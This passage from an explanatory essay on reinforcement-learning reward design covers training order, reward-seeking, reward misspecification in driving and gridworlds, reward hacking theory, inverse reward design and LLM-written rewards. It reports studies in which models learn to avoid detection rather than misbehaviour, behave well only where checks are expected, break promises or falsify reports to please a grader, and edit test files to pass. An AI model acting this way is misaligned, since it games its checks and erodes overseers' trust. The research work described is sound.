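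Other comments attributed the difference to how rare the relevant states are and whether the skills involved can improve. Few situations involve drinking juice, so an agent has to plan to reach one, whereas in almost every situation nobody dies. If fatal accidents were easy to cause, avoiding them would take skill, and the restraint might become more sophisticated. Avoiding mouldy food, for example, can already involve throwing out old food, shopping and cooking. One reply partly agreed but argued that such a restraint still does not lead the agent into more situations that would strengthen it.

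Hao's robot arm is evidence for the commenters' view. It learned to take wide detours because of the proximity penalty, so a prohibition produced a skilled behaviour, though in a task where nearly every movement affected the outcome.

A fair test of Turner's claim would compare positive and negative training on matched situations. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train models on positive traits such as truthfulness, fairness and awareness of risk, to study whether the effects last and spread to new situations. The comparison would also need models trained only to avoid the corresponding faults.

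### Whether the order of evidence matters

Turner has also suggested that good timing could prevent an agent from valuing reward itself. If its values formed around diamonds before it learned about reward, later updates towards reward might shrink to almost nothing. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, disagreed, with low confidence. As Demski understood deep networks, the loss is close to linear in the region where training moves the parameters, so the update from a piece of data would be nearly the same whenever the network saw it.

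If the loss were exactly linear, the order of the training data would make no difference. If one piece of data moved a parameter by +3 and another moved it by −2, the total would be +1 in either order. An early reward would therefore have no advantage over a late penalty of the same strength.

Demski thought this might be truer of language models than of other reinforcement learning. The distinction matters for penalties because an agent that generates its own data, unlike a model trained with DPO, may rarely produce the later examples. Order can then change what the agent learns even if each run would have the same effect at any time.

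Turner replied that the objection might be right in spirit but was too sweeping. For example, if an AI system that cares about diamonds finds out about its training and sets its own learning rate to zero, no later experience can change its values, so its values depend on the order of events.

The reply shows that order can matter in principle, but few current systems can change their own learning rate. The stage-order results are more informative about ordinary training. In those results, order mattered little for some pairs of objectives and a great deal for others. Near-linearity may hold in some training runs, but it can't be a general rule.

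### Stopping too early or too late

If early values can last, a designer might try to instil good ones and then stop changing them. Steven Byrnes examines this idea in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025). The essay concerns a hypothetical AI with broad human-level abilities that learns somewhat like a brain. One learning process improves its knowledge of the world, and another adjusts its desires to fit the reward. Designers could slow or stop the second process without stopping the first.

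If developers let training run too long, the system's desires fit the reward function too well, including its mistakes. A system rewarded for positive human feedback might force people to give it. If developers stop training too soon, the desires depend on accidents of training, such as which situations came first. Byrnes considers this path dependence a minor danger compared with the danger from vague concepts. A system that values "human flourishing" would eventually face situations unlike anything in its training, and could extend the concept in ways people would reject.

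Stopping training early would not solve the problem, because the system may learn the wrong desire first. Byrnes expects a system to learn "don't get caught being misleading" before "don't be misleading", since people react visibly when they catch the system misleading them. A safety penalty that depends on detection can therefore teach evasion from the first update.

An agent with enough foresight could also avoid situations in which a reward or penalty would change what it wants, much as Byrnes avoids cigarettes so as not to acquire a desire for them. This would protect good early values as effectively as bad ones. Byrnes regards such avoidance as a strong default for capable systems, but not inevitable, since people often welcome changes in their own desires.

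Byrnes sees more promise in pausing updates selectively. In his account, people learn compassion when others are present, and the brain stops revising it when they are absent, so most people don't gradually learn to harm absent friends, even when they would face no consequences. A designer could copy this by training the courier only on runs in rooms with a camera. The courier would then never be rewarded for unrecorded breakages, although its behaviour in other rooms would depend on how well its training generalised.

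### Why long training may favour seeking reward

The opposing view is that continued training favours whatever earns the most reward, regardless of which values the agent learned first. Suppose the courier robot's penalty for breaking a vase is 30, but a camera detects breakages only every second day. If the robot can't tell which days those are, the short route is worth 8 − 3 = 5 on average, so the best policy is always to take the long route, which is worth 6. If a light shows when the camera is on, the short route is worth 2 with the light on and 8 with it off, so the best policy is to take the short route only when the light is off.

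A robot that protects vases takes the long route every day and earns an average reward of 6. A robot that only avoids the penalty takes the short route whenever the light is off and averages 7. Further training therefore pushes the first robot towards the second robot's behaviour, however early it learned to protect vases. If the camera worked every day, both robots would earn the same reward, so training on that reward would not favour either behaviour.

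The speed of such a change depends on how common the behaviour already is, as well as on the reward. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) applies the usual policy-gradient rule to GRPO, so that a behaviour's score rises in proportion to its share of answers, π, times its average standardised advantage. If the behaviour's rewards are g standard deviations above those of the alternatives, that advantage is (1 − π)g, and the score rises in proportion to π(1 − π)g. For a behaviour in half of all answers with g = 0.1, this product is 0.025. For one in only 5 per cent of answers with g = 1, it is 0.048, so the score rises nearly twice as fast.

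The model's developers compared predicted and actual reward gains over 318 training runs. Behaviour after supervised fine-tuning helped predict behaviour after reinforcement learning, but some behaviours became much more or less common. Predictions improved when they combined how common a behaviour was at the start with how much more reward it earned than the alternatives. Initial frequency therefore affects which behaviours last, but a large enough difference in reward can outweigh it.

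Training on many different environments can also favour reward-seeking. Suppose each environment has its own successful habit, which the model shows in 10 per cent of attempts there. The model also has a general habit of working out what the grader rewards, which succeeds equally well everywhere but appears in only 0.1 per cent of attempts. Each environment strengthens its own habit in proportion to 0.1, while N environments together strengthen the general habit in proportion to 0.001N. With more than 100 environments, the general habit gains faster, and under exact updates it eventually replaces the others. If the general habit were ten times rarer at the start, it would need more than 1,000 environments to gain faster.

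*Physics of RL* describes the same kind of trade-off in a toy model. Reward-seeking that starts out rarer can still dominate if there is enough extra variety, and the boundary of the region where it dominates is roughly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Turner had conceded this possibility, and it relies on the mechanism Turner described, in which reward reinforces thinking about the grader only when such thinking leads to reward.

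Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a quantitative framework for studying how traits spread during training. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, describes the training pressures that make a trait more or less common, so that researchers can compare and test arguments that have so far been mostly qualitative. Van der Weij and colleagues tested it on several models and training set-ups.

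An agent trained with rewards may not end up pursuing reward itself. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that training could equally favour related motives, such as caring about the return credited to a single action instead of the reward for the whole episode. Agents with these different motives would behave alike in most training runs but could behave differently outside training.

### The study of OpenAI's o3

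*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward-seeking grows during training. It defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. Earning a lot of reward is not enough to count as reward-seeking, so the definition is compatible with Turner's distinction.

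A model that serves its users and one that serves its grader behave alike when the users and the grader have the same preferences. The researchers therefore made the model believe that these preferences conflicted. They retrained one copy on invented articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one style of code and users prefer the opposite. They retrained a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped. The documents described the preferences but never showed a model acting on them.

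The researchers avoided putting the preferences in the prompt because a capable model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. They needed the conflicting preference because a model that learns only about the grader's taste may assume that users share it. For a given style, the measure is

gap = logit(share of answers in that style when the grader prefers it) − logit(share when the other party prefers it)

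where logit(p) = ln[p/(1 − p)]. A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader.

They first tested the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one the users and one OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had been trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favored the grader, probably because it had not learned its role well.

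The main experiment used four saved checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of o3 that included no safety training. The researchers made 36 retrained copies of each and tested them on 14 sets of coding tasks. As training went on, the average gap in favour of the grader over users, leadership and a fictional EU law grew, while gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The rise was clear on short programming tasks and on one involving a promise, but results on two other sets were mixed.

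The promise task also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, and then could finish the task only by breaking the promise. In one condition the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty. In the other, they described the reverse:

| o3 checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Gap in logits |
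|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 0.7 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 4.2 |

The late model's honesty depended heavily on what it believed the grader wanted. Results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify a report. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break promises less often, probably because they drew attention to honesty in general.

Training that directly rewarded cheating had a stronger effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass programming tests by editing the test files. On short tasks, the average shift towards the grader's preferred style was 86 percentage points in one model, compared with 33 in its original version, and 15 in the other, compared with 2. The documents never mentioned test files, so the models had probably learned something broader than how to edit them.

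The o3 evidence comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks, and it does not show why the model follows its grader. In *A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, one of the researchers who examined o3's reasoning warns against concluding that the model simply seeks reward within an episode. OpenAI also found elaborate reasoning about tests and grading by the end of such training. That reasoning was sometimes so convoluted that researchers couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training.

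*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) applied the method to versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning and did not reproduce the effect. Højmark and colleagues had needed many revisions of their documents and training recipe, and they warn that a null result on a new model may reflect a poor set-up. The Olmo result may equally mean that o3's training had features that Olmo's lacked.

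Even so, the o3 results count against the idea that early training permanently fixes a model's motives. The model's sensitivity to the grader changed substantially during reinforcement learning, long after o3 had acquired its general knowledge and language.

### Predictions for a late penalty

The competing views make different predictions about an agent that first learns a task and later faces a penalty:

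| View | Effect of the late penalty | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Early values dominate | The agent keeps its old goal and looks for harmful routes that the penalty misses | Some early behaviours persist, but persistence of behaviour does not reveal the goal |
| Order matters little | The agent ends up much like one that had the penalty from the start | True for some pairs of training stages and false for others |
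| Desires fit the reward more closely over time | The agent learns to avoid detection, unless the designer stops or limits the updates | The argument concerns systems that do not yet exist |
| Long training favours reward-seeking | The agent obeys wherever it expects a check, and less reliably elsewhere | The o3 results fit, but the study added no penalty |

*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training* describes language models that learned shortcuts in four test environments, such as appearing safe only when a situation looked like a test. Some shortcuts spread during further training or became harder to remove, which supports the worry about early habits. Højmark and colleagues also cite preliminary evidence from 2025 that training against deceptive behaviour carried over to new situations much less well when the model was more aware of its graders. This evidence fits the reward-seeking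 view and suggests that a penalty added after long training could produce good behaviour in tests without much effect outside them.

A direct test would train agents in both orders. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) does this with small learners. Some get 2,000 rounds of task-only reward before 20,000 rounds of training in a human environment, while others train in the human environment first. For the courier, a designer could introduce the vase penalty early for one robot and late for another, train both until they break equally few vases in rooms with a camera, and then compare them in rooms without one. If early values dominate, the robot with the late penalty should break more vases in the rooms without a camera. If order matters little, the two should break about the same number there. If long training favours reward-seeking, both should become less careful in those rooms the longer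 they train.

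## How designers choose and test reward terms

Most designers set the weights of reward terms by trial and error. They write a reward function, train an agent, watch what it does, adjust the weights and train again. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues surveyed 24 experts in reinforcement learning and found that 92 per cent had designed their latest reward function this way.

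Designers who lower the penalty whenever the agent won't move tend to set it too low. The resulting penalty suits an agent that is still learning the task, but once the courier robot can deliver, the penalty is too small to make the safe route worthwhile.

### Rewards that suit one algorithm

Booth and colleagues studied how designers choose rewards by trial and error, using a small gridworld. Each episode lasts 200 steps, and the agent should avoid hunger for as many of them as possible. It can eat only where the food is, and only when it isn't thirsty. At each step it has a 10 per cent chance of becoming thirsty, and then it has to go to the water. The plain reward is 1 for every step the agent isn't hungry. Designers can instead choose a separate reward for each of the four combinations of hunger and thirst.

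The researchers trained agents on 5,196 such reward functions and ranked the functions by how long the agents stayed fed. They then changed the discount factor or the learning rate and ranked the functions again. The rankings barely agreed, scoring 0.04 to 0.12 on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. One function gave −1 in every state except the best one, where it gave 0.1. With a discount factor of 0.8, its agents were fed for 47 steps per episode, averaged over training, but with 0.99 they were fed for only 6.

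Changing the algorithm had a similar effect. With the same reward function, agents were fed for about 28 steps per episode under DDQN and 3 under A2C. A penalty that worked in a published experiment may therefore fail in another set-up, even on the same task.

### How experts go wrong

In a second study, 30 people with training in reinforcement learning, mostly PhD students, had an hour to choose a reward function, an algorithm and its settings for the same task. They tried 4.1 reward functions each on average. The best policy under the submitted reward function was the right one for the task in 83 per cent of cases when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but in only 47 per cent when they were in opposite corners.

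The most common mistake was to score each state by how good it seemed, without adding up the rewards over time. One participant chose these rewards:

| State | Reward |
|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | −1 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| Fed but thirsty | −0.35 |
| Fed and not thirsty | 1 |

The best policy under this sensible-looking order is to stay at the water and drink for ever. As a rough calculation, suppose the food is nine steps from the water and the agent is lucky enough not to get thirsty on the way. It earns 9 × 0.3 for walking there, about 10 × 1 for eating until it gets thirsty, and 9 × −1 for walking back, for a total of 3.7 over 28 steps, or about 0.13 per step. If it stays at the water and is thirsty one step in ten, it averages 0.9 × 0.3 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.17 per step.

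Booth and colleagues also found that 15 of the 22 participants they could assess had overfitted their reward to their own set-up, meaning that an earlier attempt did much better than their final choice under at least one of three standard algorithms. This criterion is loose, since a designer with four attempts and three algorithms has many chances to meet it. Both this finding and the one about invalid rewards come from a single gridworld, but the one about invalid rewards is more worrying because it doesn't depend on any learning algorithm.

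The researchers advise designers to write the reward twice, once to define the task and once, separately, to help the agent learn.

### Comparing a crash with a parked car

Some faults show up on paper, before any training. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, propose eight checks and apply them to reward functions from 19 publications. One check compares two drives that any sensible person would rank the same way. In the first, the car stays parked. In the second, it drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. The researchers could calculate both returns for nine reward functions, and seven of the nine gave the crash the higher return. (One of the seven was written for a racing game.)

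A reward function published with CARLA, a driving simulator, has a collision penalty far too small to affect any decision. The function adds 1 for every metre of progress and 0.05 for every km/h of speed gained, and subtracts 2 if the car fully leaves its lane. It weights total collision damage at 0.00002. On a one-kilometre route, a car that crashes halfway at 60 km/h and leaves its lane scores 500 + 3 − 2 = 501 before the collision penalty, while a parked car scores 0.

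### What crash rate a reward tolerates

The two remaining reward functions rank the crash below the parked car, so Knox and colleagues apply a stricter test. They look for the success rate p at which driving and staying parked have the same expected return:

return when parked = p × return of a successful drive + (1 − p) × return of a crash

One of the two functions is for crossing a road junction. It gives −0.01 for every step of 0.2 seconds, −10 for a collision and +1 for getting across. Knox and colleagues assume that a crossing takes 4 seconds and that the episode ends after 20:

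| Outcome | Steps | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses safely | 20 | −0.2 + 1 = 0.8 |
| Crashes halfway | 10 | −0.1 − 10 = −10.1 |
| Never moves | 100 | −1 |

Solving for p gives

p = (−1 + 10.1) / (0.8 + 10.1) = 0.835

A car that crashes in 16 per cent of its attempts therefore scores better than one that stays still. The crossing is about 20 metres long, so that is one crash every 110 metres. Knox and colleagues compared such figures with American accident statistics. None of the nine reward functions required safer driving than they estimated for a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17.

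By the same equation, the collision penalty would have to be about 18,000 instead of 10 to make driving worthwhile only if the car crashes less than once in 10,000 crossings. Even that may not be enough in practice if the training code clips rewards, which Knox warns about in the lecture slides *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*. Clipping limits every reward to a fixed range. If the range is −1 to 1, the penalty for a collision is no larger than the reward for a successful crossing, whatever penalty the designer chose.

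With a penalty of 18,000, an agent early in training would also learn not to drive. Knox and colleagues suggest deriving the final weight from the acceptable risk, but starting with a much smaller weight and raising it as the agent improves. Deriving the final weight this way gives the weight schedules described earlier a definite end point, which trial and error doesn't provide.

Researchers also check rewards for missing and duplicated terms. Abouelazm and colleagues reviewed driving rewards and found several with no term for passenger comfort. Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) later objected that designers have long reduced safety to a collision penalty, which doesn't account for the risks a car takes before a collision.

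Trajectory tests work only if someone thinks of a revealing pair of trajectories. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) offers a more systematic test, a coefficient that measures how well a reward function agrees with a person's preferences over a set of sample trajectories. In a study using the task from Booth and colleagues' experiments, access to the coefficient made the 11 participants 41 per cent more likely to pick a reward function that trained good agents. *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (2026) reports that the coefficient also helped people design rewards for Lunar Lander, though they still went through 40 versions.

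### Why leaving terms out is rarely safe

If a long reward function is hard to get right, a designer might write a shorter one that covers only the most important goals. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022), Skalse, Howe and colleagues ask when this is safe. They call a pair of reward functions hackable if the functions rank at least one pair of policies in opposite orders. An agent could then improve its score on the shorter function while getting worse on the true one.

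Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If the written reward counts only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, although the owner would prefer the other two. If it counts the attic and the bedroom, the written reward can't reverse the owner's preferences this way, as long as the robot cleans each room fully or not at all. Giving all the rooms equal weight can also go wrong. If their true values are 1, 1.5 and 3, the robot will choose the attic and bedroom over the kitchen, for a true value of 2.5 instead of 3.

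The safe case no longer holds once the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, in 60 per cent of runs, and another cleans the attic in 50 per cent of runs and the kitchen in every run. A reward that counts only the attic and bedroom scores the first policy 0.6 and the second 0.5. Their true values are 0.6 and 1.5, so the reward ranks the worse policy higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that, over the set of all policies, including random ones, two reward functions avoid reversals, where a change in policy raises one reward but lowers the other, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score well on the written reward, or only those that are almost deterministic, doesn't help. For a finite set of policies that don't all behave alike, some different reward function always avoids reversals,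 but it need not be a simplification of the true one. Some true rewards have no useful simplification even when the robot never acts at random.

Under the theorem, a reversal of any size between any two policies makes a reward hackable, even if training would never reach those policies. A hackable reward therefore need not lead to hacking, and Skalse and colleagues note that designers have usually been able to avoid it with some care. The result does rule out a general argument that a reward must be safe because it only omits things. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes the problem as a continuing one for language models, where goals such as truthfulness and safety have to be compressed into one score.

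### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

Designers often add rewards for useful intermediate steps. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) shows that even a small reward of this kind can produce the worst possible behaviour. Its example has three states. In the common state, the agent receives no reward and usually has to wait a long time. From there it can move to an intermediate state, where it receives a reward of −1 per step, and then to the goal, which gives a large reward M and returns it to the common state. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state indefinitely.

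Suppose the goal reward M is 100 and the average wait is 100 steps. A full cycle then lasts 102 steps and earns 100 − 1 = 99, or 0.97 per step. Now suppose the designer changes the intermediate state's reward from −1 to 5 because the agent has to pass through it. The cycle then earns 105 over 102 steps, or 1.03 per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 5 per step. The best policy under this new reward is to stay there forever, which earns −1 per step under the true reward, the lowest average possible. Even an intermediate reward of 1, a hundredth of the goal reward, makes staying there the best policy.

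Rewarding a means to the goal is especially harmful when the agent can rarely reach the goal but can collect the reward for the means repeatedly. Potential-based shaping prevents this repeated collection because it rewards the agent for entering a state but not for staying there. Hao's proximity penalty also encourages a means to the goal, keeping the robot arm away from the pillars, but the arm lost reward at every step, so it gained nothing by waiting at a safe distance.

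Reward models trained on human choices can also assign reward to things people value only as a means to something else. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables or may only want to be healthy. If people judge short clips of behaviour partly by what they expect to happen next, the standard training method attributes the value of that expected future to the states in the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, when the clips are single steps and people judge them this way, the learned reward equals the long-run value of each state, up to a constant. In their three-state example, an agent trained on this reward stays in the intermediate state.

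Something similar happened in earlier experiments with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the agent must climb a ladder on the way to a key. The learned reward was high near the top of the ladder, and the agent stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues haven't shown how common the problem is outside such cases, and their theorems cover only simple settings.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

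A different approach accepts that the written reward will be wrong somewhere. In inverse reward design, which Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, introduced, the agent treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants. The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the environments they had in mind:

P(written reward | true reward) ∝ exp(β × true return of the resulting behaviour in the training environment)

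β represents how good the designer is at choosing rewards. Combining the formula with a prior gives a probability for each possible true reward.

Suppose the courier's designer wrote a reward without a vase penalty. The robot's prior gives equal probability to two possibilities: the owner doesn't care about vases, or each broken vase lowers the true reward by 50. For simplicity, assume that the designer could have written only no penalty or a large one, and that β = 1.

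If the training building had vases, leaving out the penalty would have sent the robot down the short route. That route is worth 8 if vases don't matter and 8 − 0.2 × 50 = −2 if they do, while the long route is worth 6 either way. A designer who cared about vases would have left out the penalty with probability exp(−2) / [exp(−2) + exp(6)], or about 0.0003, compared with 0.88 for a designer who didn't care. So the robot can infer that vases almost certainly don't matter.

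If the training building had no vases, both written rewards would have led to the same behaviour. The omission therefore gives no evidence about vases, and the two possibilities stay equally likely. In a new building with vases, the short route is worth either 8 or −2, so a cautious robot takes the long route.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested this in gridworlds where a robot trained on grass and dirt then encountered lava. The robot planned cautiously over the possible rewards, avoided the lava, and did substantially better than one that optimized the reward as written. It did so even when it had no built-in lava detector and had to work from raw observations. The method assumes designers like the experts in Booth and colleagues' study, whose rewards often worked only in the easier layouts. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) extends the method to designers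 who write a separate reward for each of several environments, and combines those rewards into one.

This caution also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are harmless. Exact inference is impractical in large problems because it requires working out the behaviour that each possible written reward would produce.

### Language models that write rewards

Since 2023, researchers have also used language models to write reward functions as code. *Chain of Uncertain Rewards with Large Language Models for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes two influential systems. Text2Reward turns a task description into code with readable terms. Eureka writes several candidate reward functions, trains agents on them, and revises the code based on how the agents perform. *Progress Reward Model for Reinforcement Learning via Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such systems often need human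 feedback or an extensive search because they treat a complex task as a single whole.

Recent systems search for reward terms more systematically. *EvoNav* (2026) starts from a template for robot navigation, with a bonus for arriving, a penalty for collisions and a term for distance to the goal. After each round of training, a language model receives each candidate's results on several measures and edits the terms and weights to fix specific weaknesses. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps a pool of reward terms that have worked and builds each new reward as a weighted sum of them, so that a revision doesn't lose a good term. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) adds diagnostics from training to flag common failures in generated rewards.

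These systems automate trial and error, so they can have the same faults. A search that trains every candidate reward function with one algorithm can overfit to that algorithm, and a search that scores candidates after short training runs can favour penalties that only suit an agent early in training.

### Weighting safety rules by their reliability

Reward models for language models sometimes score an answer on many separate safety rules, such as respecting privacy or avoiding discrimination. The designer then has to weight the rules. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, had a language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on ten rules. The more evenly a rule's ratings were spread over the scale, the less often the rule picked the answer that people preferred. The correlation between this spread, measured as entropy H, and accuracy was −0.93. Their method therefore gives each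 rule a weight proportional to

exp(−H/2)

and needs no further training. The researchers tested it on RewardBench, where a reward model has to choose the better of two answers:

| Weighting of the rules | All safety tests | Requests the model should decline ("Do Not Answer") | Harmless requests that sound dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 76.4% | 66.4% | 53.6% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% | 79.4% | 70.4% |
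| Weights from a trained network | 86.0% | 77.2% | 73.6% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% | 91.9% | 72.4% |

Most of the gain over equal weights came from a single category. With a different base model, the overall score rose from 77.7 to 83.1 per cent. Scoring each rule separately also has an advantage over using a single overall score. A model trained only on overall preferences nearly always favoured refusals, so it got just 13.6 per cent of the harmless requests right.

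But entropy is an imperfect guide to reliability. A rule that gives every answer the same rating has zero entropy and gets the highest possible weight, even though it can't tell good answers from bad. A rule that separates them perfectly has high entropy if half the answers are bad. Li and colleagues support the method with a proof, but it assumes the point in question, that a high-entropy rule doesn't rate better answers higher. They also tested only reward models, so it is unknown whether a language model trained with these weights would be safer.

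### Harms that no term measures

Suppose the courier's wheels scratch the floor, but no reward term or test score measures scratches. A language model that revises the reward based on deliveries and broken vases has no information about the damage, and reweighting existing rules can't add a missing one. Comparing trajectories reveals the scratches only if the recordings show the floor and someone looks at it. Inverse reward design makes the robot careful on a kind of floor that was absent from the training building. But if that floor was present and the designer overlooked the scratches, the method treats the missing penalty as evidence that scratches don't matter.

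Side-effect penalties come closest to an automatic check because they measure change in general, but they can only detect changes that the agent's model of the world represents. None of these methods can guarantee that a reward covers every serious harm, so people still need to inspect what trained agents do and look for harms the designers did not anticipate.
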